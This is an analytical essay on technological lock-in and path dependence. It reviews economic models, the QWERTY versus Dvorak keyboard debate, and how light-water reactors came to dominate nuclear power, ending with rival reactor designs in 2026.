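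Cowan's thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, finds that with increasing returns the authority eventually knows that it will use only one technology, whereas without them it never knows that it has eliminated any. Simulations in the thesis also suggest that stronger learning effects bring earlier lock-in and a higher chance of settling on the inferior option. The first table shows a similar effect on speed. If each buyer adds 0.2 instead of 0.1, the decisive lead falls from 21 to 11 and the average wait falls from 441 buyers to 121, which leaves less time to find out what the other design can do.

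Experience can hold back a lone user in another way. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models people who become more productive with a technology as they use it, but only up to a ceiling, so they must keep moving to better technologies to go on improving. They lose some of their expertise with each move, and more with a bigger leap. The prospect of that loss may stop them from moving at all.

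These traps can be easy to avoid. Harrison and colleagues study a seller who knows that one of two theories of demand is true. In one of their examples, both theories predict that half the customers will buy at a price of 1, so a seller who keeps charging 1 will never learn which theory is right, however many customers come. But a seller who always avoids prices at which the two theories nearly agree will learn the truth with certainty, and exponentially fast. The equivalent for technology would be always to keep some trials of the neglected design going, much like the small but permanent yearly chance of success that would make eventual arrival certain. Building another experimental power station, though, costs far more than trying another price in a shop.

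### From a lost market to a lost capability

In both tables, B already works when the first buyer arrives. Everyone knows what it offers, and the only uncertainty is whether people will buy it. If A takes the market, it displaces B, but nothing in the model prevents people from building B.

Arthur expects the past to contain a "fossil record" of excluded technologies that might have done as well as the winners. His main candidate is the steam car. Petrol cars gained their decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were for a while better than the steam cars of the day. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and the small lead grew, although steam cars still came in dozens of forms in 1904. As evidence that steam might have been the better choice, Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study, which concluded that engineers could design a steam system weighing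 about as much as an ordinary car's, with fuel costs no higher. But the study is also evidence that an early lead doesn't exclude rivals permanently, because some seventy years after steam lost its lead, government engineers could still take up the design and estimate how it would perform.

Losing a market means losing a capability only under further assumptions. Suppose each design in the second table has a ceiling on its payoff, as in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model. A's payoff can never exceed 20, B's could reach 40, and some important capability needs a payoff of 25, so only B can provide it. B would reach 25 after 70 buyers, but it never gets its first buyer. This is the closest that models of this kind come to a counterexample to the completion conjecture, and it works only if B can improve only through its buyers.

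People outside the market also improve technologies. A university laboratory or an army might raise B's starting payoff from 4 to 21 without selling a single unit, and since A has stopped at 20, every new buyer would then choose B. Progress on A could also help B. In *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, Francetich and Kreps (2023) observe that what an employer learns about one job candidate may also be information about others with similar qualifications. Technologies are often related in this way, since better steel or better instruments developed for A may help B as well. The models of Arthur and Cowan leave this out, but Bostrom relies largely on it when he says that general progress will make neglected routes cheap.

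Arthur says his results hold for any number of competing designs, but in his model all of them are present from the start. In practice, someone may introduce a new design after the market has settled. David gives the example of microwave transmission, which in the 1950s began to undermine the regulations that had shaped American telecommunications. The break-up of the telephone company AT&T eventually followed, and it opened new paths for digital technologies. A newcomer like this may provide the capability of a design that lost earlier without reviving that design, which is Bostrom's indirect route.

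The absorbing barrier is itself an assumption, since it makes the chance that anyone buys B again exactly zero. If an outside shock had any constant yearly chance of reopening the market, no lock-in would last for ever. *Technology adoption in an OLG model with forward-looking agents* (2011) concludes, contrary to Arthur, that no technology can stay dominant in the long run. Its overlapping-generations (OLG) model makes different assumptions from his: users look ahead, benefit from a technology throughout their lives and face random changes in payoffs.

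David warns against concluding from this that lock-ins are unimportant, because outside innovations do not constantly reach every part of the economy.

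## The case that harmful lock-in is rare, tested on the QWERTY keyboard

In Arthur's second example, a hundred people in a row buy the design that leaves them worse off as a group, and nobody tries to stop them. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that real markets behave like this. They argue that if everybody could gain from switching to the better design, somebody could profit by arranging the switch. They accept that past choices constrain later ones, but think people rarely stay with a bad choice when they know of a better one they could afford.

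### How a better design can buy its way in

Puffert explains their argument using Arthur's payoffs, in which A starts at 10 points and gains 0.1 with each buyer, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. A firm that owns B, perhaps through a patent, can sell it below cost to early buyers and raise the price later.

The firm can profit from owning B. Its discounts to the first 20 buyers total 63 points, the same amount a government would have to pay in subsidies. From then on B is the better product, because A has no buyers and still offers 10, and the firm can charge up to the difference. It recovers the discounts with the 41st buyer and could be 885 points ahead by the hundredth. If another firm owned A, it could offer discounts too, but B's owner can afford to outbid it because a hundred buyers get more total value from B than from A.

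This depends on whether the owner knows that B will overtake A, can afford the early losses, and can stop rivals from selling cheap copies of B later. Liebowitz and Margolis think people can often meet such conditions. If nobody owns the better design, users may still be able to agree among themselves to adopt it.

If even that would cost more than the better design is worth, they say, keeping the old design is the right decision. A firm does the same when it keeps an old machine because running it costs less than buying and running a new one. They hold that an inferior design lasts only where switching would cost more than it gains.

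### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis complain that writers on path dependence give plausible examples of harmless cases and then draw conclusions about harmful ones. To separate the two kinds of case, they define three degrees of path dependence.

First-degree path dependence does no harm. Someone who parts their hair on the left on a whim may do so for life and be happy with it. In second-degree path dependence, people make the best choice they can with what they know, and later discover that another would have been better. They may regret the choice and find it expensive to undo, but Liebowitz and Margolis do not call the outcome inefficient, because nobody could have known. In third-degree path dependence, people take the worse path although they know, or could have found out, that a better one is within reach. Liebowitz and Margolis call this error "remediable",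 meaning that there is, or once was, a feasible way to recognise and reach the better outcome.

They illustrate the degrees with the contest between two video recorder formats, VHS and Beta. People wanted the same format as their friends and the rental shops, so one was likely to win. If the two were equally good and VHS won by luck, the result was first-degree. If Beta later turned out to be better in ways that early buyers could not have foreseen, it was second-degree. It was third-degree if most early buyers preferred Beta but each bought VHS, unaware that the others agreed. It would also be third-degree if everyone today would gain from moving to Beta, even after paying for the move, and nobody moved. (In fact they think that VHS deserved to win because its tapes played for longer.)

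Only third-degree path dependence conflicts with the standard economic view that markets lead to efficient outcomes. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis know of no demonstrated case of it.

Even if they are right, the completion conjecture does not follow. They measure efficiency by discounted benefits and costs, so by their standard a society makes no mistake if it never develops a design because the design never seems worth the expense. But that society could permanently lack a capability. Their argument does make this less likely for very valuable capabilities, because the greater the benefits of a neglected design, the more someone can afford to spend on reviving it.

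### Replies from David and Puffert

David replies that Liebowitz and Margolis define third-degree path dependence so narrowly that it can hardly occur. It requires that everyone would be better off switching, even after paying for the negotiations and compensating anyone who loses. Rational people would already have switched in that situation, so such cases must be as "scarce as hens' teeth". He calls this a "taxonomic gambit" because Liebowitz and Margolis reserve the label "serious" for a nearly impossible case and then observe that serious cases are hard to find.

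He also objects to how they treat the cost of escape. If leaving a bad standard would cost a billion dollars and gain half a billion, people should stay, but they may still be worse off than if they had chosen differently at the start. David's example is the repair of old software before the year 2000. Economists count such repairs as productive investment, but part of the expense could equally be the delayed cost of earlier, hasty decisions.

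Puffert's main objection is that the owner of B in the example knows what B will offer its hundredth buyer, but people rarely know that about a new product in an untested market. Buyers and suppliers may all believe, wrongly, that A will stay ahead. He adds that Arthur and David had such cases in mind from the beginning. Liebowitz and Margolis would call these cases second-degree. Both sides agree that people can end up with a worse design through ignorance, but they seem to be asking different questions about it. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether anyone could have done better, while David and Puffert ask how it happened and what was lost.

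Puffert also gives an example that comes close to the third degree. British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons, many of them owned by the collieries. The historian Peter Scott estimated that replacing them with large modern ones would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and brought society a return of about 24%. But the railways would have saved little until most of the small wagons had been replaced, and regulations required them to carry the old wagons at set rates or compensate the owners. The small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War.

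Puffert thinks the case supports Liebowitz and Margolis's claim that a bad outcome persists only where fixing it costs too much. But the cost came largely from ownership rules, and the problem went away soon after those rules changed. He is not sure the case meets their definition, because Scott did not ask whether the benefits would have justified the cost of changing the rules.

### How QWERTY won

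Christopher Latham Sholes developed the QWERTY layout in the early 1870s with his partner James Densmore. Each key on their typewriter swung a metal bar up to the paper, and neighbouring bars tended to jam when a typist struck their keys in quick succession. Sholes arranged the keys partly to prevent this. The gunmaker Remington began selling the machine in 1874.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, emphasises the role of teaching in QWERTY's success over rival layouts. Typing schools and manuals taught eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY before they taught it on any other keyboard. Office managers then bought QWERTY machines because they could hire people trained on them, and students learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. David concluded that the industry had standardised prematurely "on the wrong system".

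Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, concluded instead that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. In discussing the keyboard's early history, they mostly attack a simpler story that other writers had popularised. In July 1888, Frank McGurrin, a court stenographer who had memorised the QWERTY keyboard, beat a two-finger typist using a rival machine, the Caligraph, in a contest in Cincinnati. In the popular version, McGurrin was the world's only touch typist, so his choice of machine determined which keyboard everyone adopted.

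In their *Reason* article *Typing Errors*, the two economists report finding many such contests in *The New York Times* for 1888 and 1889. McGurrin won another in New York within weeks at 95.8 words a minute, but the runner-up typed 95.2. The following February, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and a colleague typed 129 on the same make while blindfolded. Several rival makers did well, though all eventually switched to QWERTY.

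Contests like these disprove the story about a single lucky victory, but Puffert points out that David's account did not depend on it. David thought the Cincinnati contest mattered mainly because it showed that touch typing worked, at a time when teachers taught it only on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that rival makers could have trained typists themselves, since most early customers were offices with no typists yet. Manufacturers were still running placement services for typists in 1923. But Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis give no evidence that makers offered such training in the years when QWERTY became dominant. He concludes that the answer depends on how much early teaching came from makers and how much from independent schools, and nobody has settled this. David's explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests.

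### Is the Dvorak keyboard better?

August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, and William Dealey patented a rival layout in 1936. Dvorak claimed that people learned it faster, typed faster on it and tired less. His studies were poor evidence because they compared pupils of different ages, from different schools, who took different tests.

The most dramatic figures come from a 1944 US Navy report. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines for two hours a day, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 words a minute to 56, an increase of 75%. Another 18 typists, who started at an average of 29 words a minute, received further training on QWERTY and improved by only 28%. Later writers, including David, repeated the claim that retraining on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days.

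Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that many of these writers had read the report, since they could not get it from the large libraries they tried. They eventually found a copy with an organization called Dvorak International, in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. The report did not explain how the Navy had chosen either group of typists, and it gave intelligence and dexterity scores only for the Dvorak group. Those typists scored about average for intelligence and well above average for dexterity but started out slow, so they had plenty of room to improve on any keyboard.

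The two groups' scores were not comparable either. For the Dvorak group, the report used each typist's first and last test. For the QWERTY group, it averaged the first four tests and the last four, because three of the typists had scored zero at the start. Averaging is a reasonable way to handle a score of zero, but doing it for only the QWERTY group raised that group's starting speed and lowered its final speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Without it, the gain would have been about 50%, much closer to the Dvorak group's 75%.

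According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Dvorak himself ran the experiment while serving as a naval officer. He also stood to earn money from the patent. A simpler reason for doubt is that an investment that repays itself in ten days returns about 2,200% a year, and employers with large typing pools would have had to ignore that return for decades.

Strong ran his own test for the US government in 1956. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day, and they needed well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. He then kept training them on Dvorak while ten typists of matching skill practised on QWERTY. The QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that the government would never recover the cost of retraining and should give its typists more QWERTY practice instead.

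Dvorak's supporters consider this study biased too. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, they complain that Liebowitz and Margolis have an agenda and left out facts about Strong while exposing the faults of earlier research. Bias would matter most for Strong's finding that the QWERTY group progressed faster, because only 20 people took part and no other study in the debate repeated that comparison.

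His estimate of the retraining time has better support. In 1973, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster than their old QWERTY speed after 104 hours on Dvorak. A 1978 study at Oregon State University found that typists reached 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours. Neither study gave a comparison group extra practice on QWERTY.

In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, Leonard West (1998) avoided the problem of comparing different people by timing the same eight typists on both keyboards. All were experienced on QWERTY, with speeds from 45 to 81 words a minute. They typed common pairs of letters 4.0% faster on Dvorak. This is the cleanest comparison available, but eight people is a very small sample, and typing isolated pairs of letters is different from typing ordinary text.

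Other estimates are close to West's. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, while the design expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. Liebowitz and Margolis take the low figures to mean that Dvorak has no clear advantage. The economist Neil Kay draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), arguing that in an ordinary competitive market, even an advantage of a few per cent should be enough to beat a rival unless something prevents it.

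Suppose a typist needs 100 hours of retraining on a new keyboard layout to get back to her old speed, and she then becomes 4% faster. She saves a little over two minutes in every hour of typing, so she has to type for about 2,600 hours to make up for the retraining time. That is about two years for someone who types five hours every working day, and about seven years for someone who types one hour every day. An employer who paid for the course would lose the benefit if she left. She could also have spent the 100 hours improving her typing on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis therefore seem right that most existing typists have little reason to switch.

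Beginners have no old habits to unlearn. Their main reason to choose QWERTY is that nearly every keyboard they will use has it. This is what David means by lock-in, because each person's choice depends on everyone else's, even though the loss is only a few per cent.

### Accident or good engineering?

Kay also tested two stories about how Sholes arranged the keys. One is that he put all the letters of TYPEWRITER in one row so that salesmen could type the word quickly. The word uses seven different letters, and the top letter row has ten of the 26 places. If Sholes had placed the letters at random, the probability of all seven landing in that row would be

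(10/26) × (9/25) × (8/24) × … × (4/20) ≈ 0.00018,

or about one in 5,000. For any one row it is about one in 2,500, because the middle row then also had ten letters and the bottom row had too few. Kay concludes that the salesmen's story is very probably true.

The test only rules out random placement, though, and nobody believes Sholes placed the letters at random. Kay's own work gives another reason why E and I, two of the seven letters, are in the top row.

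He found this reason by testing the other story, that Sholes used a list of common letter pairs to keep those letters' bars apart. The machine had 44 bars in a ring, so each bar had two neighbours among the other 43, and the probability that a given pair would be neighbours by chance was 2/43, or less than 5%. Even for a list of a dozen common pairs, a random arrangement had a better than even chance of separating every pair, so the list would hardly have helped.

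Kay found that Sholes seems instead to have looked for letters that rarely occur together in English, such as X and F, and made their bars neighbours. The bars for numbers and punctuation separated 12 letters from all the others, so he needed to do this only for some of the remaining 14. Putting E and I in the top row kept those vowels away from other letters. Kay tested the arrangement on Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, and found only 146 places where neighbouring bars would strike one after the other. An alphabetical keyboard would have produced 5,599.

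Galbraith and Kay (2025) add in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that the Dvorak layout would have produced 2,358 on the same machine. QWERTY was therefore the better design in the 1870s.

Typewriter makers moved to a different mechanism around 1900, which made the old arrangement much less useful for preventing jams. Kay concluded in 2011 that QWERTY was "highly path-dependent" because it was an excellent solution to a problem that no longer exists. He and Galbraith rejected that conclusion in 2025. They call the layout a deliberate piece of engineering that Sholes and Densmore protected as a trade secret, and they now think the salesmen's story is unlikely.

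Their evidence for the secret is that Sholes's 1878 patent shows the layout in a drawing but does not claim it, and that some 600 surviving documents barely mention keyboard design. But secrecy isn't the only possible explanation. In 2011, Kay himself suggested that people wrote little about the layout because the mechanical problems seemed harder.

They also argue that QWERTY survives because it is still fast. Typing is quicker when consecutive letters fall to different hands, and QWERTY alternates hands in four of the five most common groups of three letters. But this measure is narrow. Among the ten most common pairs of letters listed in Kay's 2011 paper, QWERTY alternates hands in five and Dvorak in seven, so the result depends on whether one counts pairs or groups of three. West timed typists directly and found them faster on Dvorak.

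Galbraith and Kay also argue that anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with free software, yet hardly anyone abandons QWERTY. But people who switch layouts still have to relearn how to type. Densmore had this difficulty himself in 1872, when he wrote to his stepson on the newly rearranged machine that he "had to unlearn as well as learn".

QWERTY can be a case of path dependence even if Sholes designed it well and deliberately, as long as people still use it after the reasons for choosing it have gone. This appears to have happened. Galbraith and Kay's best evidence, how well Sholes solved the jamming problem, explains why people chose the layout in the 1870s better than it explains why they use it now.

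### Displaced, but still available

Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case on the question they care about most, which is whether typists or employers passed up large, obtainable gains. Nobody has shown that they did, and the Navy report, which seemed to show it, is unreliable. An experiment described in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) also supports their view. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether people in a laboratory market would stay with an inferior product, and found no case in which they did. They concluded that the problem exists mainly "in the minds of theorists". But the participants had not spent years training their fingers, as typists have, so the experiment is weaker evidence about habits like typing.

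QWERTY's dominance also did not stop people from developing alternatives. Dvorak and Dealey patented their keyboard more than sixty years after Sholes designed his. Time magazine reported that most typewriter makers would supply it, though they had sold only 1,000 machines. After the 1944 report, the Navy ordered several thousand more, but the Treasury blocked the purchase. Other inventors patented new layouts in 1937 and 1992, and Shai Coleman designed another, Colemak, in 2006. Although QWERTY displaced Dvorak, Dvorak is still available.

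Keyboards were an easy case for the completion conjecture, however. In the 1930s a workshop could convert a typewriter to a new layout for five dollars. Dvorak's keyboard also worked as well for its first user as it would have for its millionth, whereas design B in Arthur's example needed many buyers before it became any good. Lock-in is much more likely to stop a design from ever working if the design has to improve through use and each attempt is expensive.

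## Light-water reactors and the designs they displaced

Nuclear power is a much harder test for the completion conjecture than keyboards, because new kinds of nuclear power station cost billions of dollars and improve mainly as people build and run more of them. According to recent International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts, about five in six of the world's 400-odd power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to slow the reaction's neutrons and carry away its heat. About one in ten uses heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. The rest are British gas-cooled reactors, Soviet-designed graphite reactors, and a handful cooled by liquid sodium or helium. In the popular account, the US Navy happened to choose light water for its submarines and so shut out better designs.

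### How the designs differ

A reactor uses neutrons to split atoms, usually of uranium-235. Each split releases heat and more neutrons, which split further atoms. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons. They also need a coolant to carry the heat towards a turbine.

In a light-water reactor, ordinary water both cools the core and slows the neutrons, which keeps the core small. But ordinary water also absorbs neutrons, so fuel makers have to raise the share of uranium-235 from the 0.7% found in natural uranium to as much as 5% for American reactors. The water reaches about 300°C, and only high pressure keeps it from boiling away. If a large pipe breaks, the water turns to steam and the fuel can overheat.

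| Design | Moderator | Coolant | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | The same water | Compact core | High pressure, enriched fuel |
| Gas-cooled | Graphite | Carbon dioxide or helium | High temperatures, useful to industry | Large core, since gas carries heat poorly |
| Heavy water | Heavy water | Usually heavy water | Runs on natural uranium and refuels while running | Heavy water is costly to separate |
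| Sodium-cooled | None | Liquid sodium | Low pressure, can breed fuel | Sodium burns in air and reacts with water |
| Molten-salt | Usually graphite | Salt with the fuel dissolved in it | Near-normal pressure, and the fuel can drain away in an emergency | Hot salt corrodes metal |

Government interest in sodium-cooled reactors came mainly from their ability to breed fuel. Fast neutrons can turn uranium-238, which makes up 99.3% of natural uranium, into plutonium more quickly than the reactor burns plutonium. In the 1950s, planners thought uranium was scarce, so a reactor that made more fuel than it used seemed essential.

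### From submarines to power stations

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) traces the dominance of light water to the nuclear propulsion programme that Hyman Rickover ran for the US Navy from the late 1940s. Diesel engines need air, so diesel submarines, unlike nuclear ones, have to stay near the surface much of the time. Westinghouse developed a water-cooled reactor for the programme and General Electric a sodium-cooled one. Rickover chose water before some studies of reactor types were complete. The water-cooled *Nautilus* went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. The sodium reactor went into the next submarine, the *Seawolf*, but it proved unsuited to use at sea and the Navy replaced it with a water-cooled one, according to *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* (Vine, 2011), a paper written for a US government commission. By the end of 1960 the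 Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction.

The first large American civilian nuclear power station came out of the same programme. Rickover had been working on a reactor for an aircraft carrier, and he proposed a power station so that he could continue the work if the Navy shelved the carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran American nuclear development, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, and Vine calls it an unqualified success.

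Engineers at the time could not tell which design would be cheapest. Cowan cites Theodore Stern's 1954 summary of cost studies, which estimated the cost of electricity per kilowatt-hour at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) for a boiling-water reactor, 6.5 for a fast breeder, 6.8 for a pressurised-water reactor and 10.3 for a sodium-cooled reactor with a graphite moderator. The boiling-water and pressurised-water reactors are the two kinds of light-water reactor. Stern warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty. Because the estimates were so uncertain, a design that already worked in submarines, and that two large companies knew how to build, had a considerable advantage.

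The rush to order nuclear plants began in 1963, when General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek station in New Jersey at a fixed price and cover any overruns. The company promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60% below the Atomic Energy Commission's figure from a year earlier. Within four years American utilities had ordered 75 nuclear plants, all of them light-water. The utilities had to trust that the new reactors would perform as promised, because in 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926.

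General Electric and Westinghouse sold their early light-water plants below cost, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect the owner of a better design to do. But light-water reactors were already in the lead, so this pricing strategy can entrench a leading design as well as rescue a neglected one.

Europe began with other designs. For more than a decade after the war, the United States had a monopoly on enriched uranium, so other countries needed reactors that ran on natural uranium. Canada chose heavy water. Britain and France chose gas-cooled graphite reactors, which could also make plutonium for bombs, and by the late 1950s Britain was among the world's leading producers of nuclear electricity. The United States then began to share its technology and subsidise reactors in Europe, but only types it had tested at home. France had hoped that Euratom, the European atomic energy community, would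 spread its gas-cooled design. Instead, a French manufacturer licensed Westinghouse's light-water reactor in the late 1960s, and in 1970 France decided to build a series of them. According to Cowan, American orders reassured the Europeans about light water, and the Europeans' willingness to drop their own designs in turn reassured American utilities.

A serious American rival reached the market only after this. General Atomics won orders for ten large helium-cooled reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, but its customers cancelled all of them. Growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply after the 1973 oil embargo, and utilities cancelled about 120 reactors in all, so Vine attributes the loss partly to weak demand. But weak demand does not explain why utilities cancelled the gas reactors first. Cowan notes that three of the six utilities involved were also planning light-water stations and cancelled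 none of those.

Lower costs from experience probably explain only part of light water's lead. Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing one plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second cut it by a further 4%. Gains that fade so quickly would let a rival catch up after a few plants, so in Arthur's model they might not be enough for lock-in. Fuel factories, trained operators and the belief that light water was the safe choice probably sustained the lead for longer.

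### Was light water the worse design?

Cowan writes that light water "is considered inferior to other technologies". He defines the superior technology as the one that would bring the greatest net benefit if it alone survived, but nobody can observe that benefit for the designs that lost. His best evidence is the load factor, the share of its maximum possible output that a plant delivers. In IAEA figures up to 1987, heavy-water reactors outperformed light-water ones on this measure. If each country counts once, light water does much better, because Belgium and Sweden ran their plants extremely well, but heavy water still comes out ahead. Cowan adds that Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors had been more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s.

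John Lindberg, then a doctoral student in nuclear risk communication, argues in Nuclear Engineering International that light-water reactors also use fuel inefficiently and handle waste poorly, because the Navy wanted them for propulsion and was not trying to optimise fuel use or waste.

This evidence shows that at least two rivals could run well, but it is much weaker evidence that the world chose badly. Load factors leave out construction costs, and Cowan acknowledges that his figures do not control for differences in regulation. Fuel efficiency also mattered less than planners expected, because prospectors kept finding uranium. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this looks like second-degree path dependence at most. Stern's figures suggest that nobody in the 1950s could have known which design was best, although the Atomic Energy Commission's wish for more research suggests that people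 could have found out more before committing.

### The rivals' own records

The opposing explanation is that the rivals had a fair chance and did badly. In Vine's account, early demonstrations helped eliminate options that were "too challenging, less safe, or uneconomic". The Atomic Energy Commission's demonstration programme, which began in 1955, covered nearly every plausible type of reactor. One reactor, at Piqua, Ohio, used an organic liquid as both coolant and moderator and closed after two years. Many of the demonstrations worked technically, but none, including the small light-water plants, produced electricity as cheaply as coal or oil.

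Sodium-cooled reactors have the worst record after the *Seawolf*. A sodium-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor at Hallam, Nebraska, suffered several component failures and closed two years after it opened in 1964. At Fermi 1, near Detroit, a blockage kept coolant from part of the core in 1966, and some fuel melted. The plant restarted in 1970 and ran for about another year. France's Superphénix, a 1,200-megawatt breeder, joined the grid in 1986 and closed in 1997 after design and operating troubles.

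Other sodium reactors ran well for decades. EBR-II, a 19-megawatt experimental reactor in Idaho, operated successfully from 1964 until the mid-1990s. Russia's BN-600, which started in 1980, had sodium leaks every year from 1992 to 1995, some of them with fires, but Vine rates its performance since then as very good. He thinks Fermi 1 was premature because its builders lacked the experience that EBR-II would have given them.

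The American gas reactors followed a similar pattern. At Peach Bottom, a 40-megawatt plant in Pennsylvania, the graphite sleeves around the first load of fuel cracked. Engineers corrected the fault in the second load, and the plant was available 66% of the time over its life. Its successor, Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, was eight times larger and had many untried features. Water from the bearings of its helium circulators leaked into the reactor, more than 1,000 gallons over the plant's life, and each leak required long repairs. When the plant closed in 1989, it had delivered 15% of its potential output.

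Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the American advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, concludes in his 2021 report *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* that the sodium-cooled, gas-cooled and molten-salt designs now on offer are unlikely to be significantly safer than light-water reactors. Sodium can burn, for example, and a molten-salt reactor gives off radioactive gases that solid fuel would mostly hold in. If he is right, choosing one of these reactor types in 1955 would have replaced the hazards of light-water reactors with different ones.

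Some hazards, like sodium's flammability, are inherent in the material, and practice cannot remove them. Fort St. Vrain's leaking bearings were an ordinary engineering mistake that builders would usually correct in the next plant, but no next plant was built. Light-water reactors also had early trouble with fuel and corrosion, but the Navy and the utilities kept paying for more of them until the problems were fixed.

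Countries that kept developing rival designs give a rough idea of what such persistence would have achieved. Canada's heavy-water reactors ran well and sold abroad. Vine counted 50 reactors of this design or derived from it in seven countries in 2011. Britain's gas-cooled programme did worse. Britain built each station bigger than the last, so it never gained from repeating a design, and it sold no reactor of its later types abroad. It eventually bought a Westinghouse-designed light-water reactor. Sustained support made these rivals dependable, but none became so much cheaper that other countries abandoned light-water reactors.

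### How much licensing explains

Lindberg, in Nuclear Engineering International, argues that nuclear regulations developed alongside light-water reactors and therefore disadvantage other designs. He thinks the problem is worst in countries that follow the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose rules he calls highly prescriptive and legalistic. For instance, a rule that specifies how to cool the core after a water pipe breaks gives little guidance to designers of reactors that contain no water.

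Licensing cannot explain how light-water reactors became dominant. American utilities had ordered 75 of them by 1967, before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission existed. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, was sponsoring gas and sodium reactors at the time, and it approved the gas-cooled Fort St. Vrain reactor in 1968. France and Britain adopted light-water reactors under their own regulators.

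Rules better explain why the rivals took so long to return, but recent American experience suggests that they were not an absolute barrier. On 4 March 2026 the NRC (2026) authorised a construction permit for TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026) describes it as the first permit the NRC has issued for a commercial power reactor that does not use light water. The Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor* (2026) points out that the NRC granted it under its existing licensing framework. According to Modern Power Systems' *TerraPower wins first NRC permit for advanced reactor construction*, the NRC finished its review in 18 months instead of the planned 27.

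That speed came with strong political support, including a law to modernise the NRC and several presidential orders, so it may be little evidence of how a company without such backing would have fared twenty years ago. A permit also provides no evidence about developers who never applied because they expected the rules to stop them.

Customers were at least as reluctant as regulators. Utility executives surveyed by the Electric Power Research Institute in the early 1980s wanted simpler and safer reactors but rejected every radical departure from proven technology. New designs also lack suppliers. X-energy, which designs helium-cooled reactors, has had to build its own fuel factory in Tennessee. Its subsidiary TRISO-X (2026) expects the factory to be the first commercial US plant dedicated to this kind of fuel, and to supply up to 11 reactors. Buyers of light-water reactors don't need to pay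 for a fuel factory. This is an example of what Paul David called technical interrelatedness, and changing the licensing rules would not remove it.

### The rivals in late 2026

TerraPower's plant is the furthest along of the American revivals intended to sell electricity at full commercial scale. It would produce 345 megawatts, or up to 500 for short periods by drawing on heat stored in tanks of molten salt. Construction officially began in April, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). The main contractor, Bechtel, left in September. TerraPower is looking for a replacement and says the plant will still enter service in 2031, according to Bleizeffer's *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* (2026).

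Kairos Power, a Californian company, uses molten salt only as a coolant and keeps its uranium in solid pebbles, which avoids having to handle liquid fuel. It has permits for two reactors at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Hermes 1 is a small test reactor that will generate no electricity. Hermes 2 should supply 50 megawatts from 2030, and Google has agreed to take power from Kairos's reactors for its data centres, according to Inc. Russia. Work on Hermes 2 started in April 2026. By September, Kairos had finished the first phase of tests on a mock-up of its reactor cavity, according to World Nuclear News' *Kairos completes first phase of testing in ETU 3 reactor mockup* (2026).

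The helium-cooled design has also returned. On 9 November the NRC issued a permit for X-energy's reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase* (Patel, 2026) reports that it is the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly six decades. The plant would supply the chemical works with both steam and power. The permit was the third of the year for an advanced reactor, but the second went to a small boiling-water reactor, so light water is also competing for the new market.

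China is ahead of the United States in operating these designs. Its two helium-cooled reactors at Shidao Bay entered commercial service in December 2023. In January 2026, China began building a plant at Xuwei, on the east coast, that combines gas-cooled and pressurised-water reactors and will mainly make steam for industry, according to *CNNC, IAEA sign HTGR cooperation agreement to share China's advanced nuclear experience* in the state-run Global Times.

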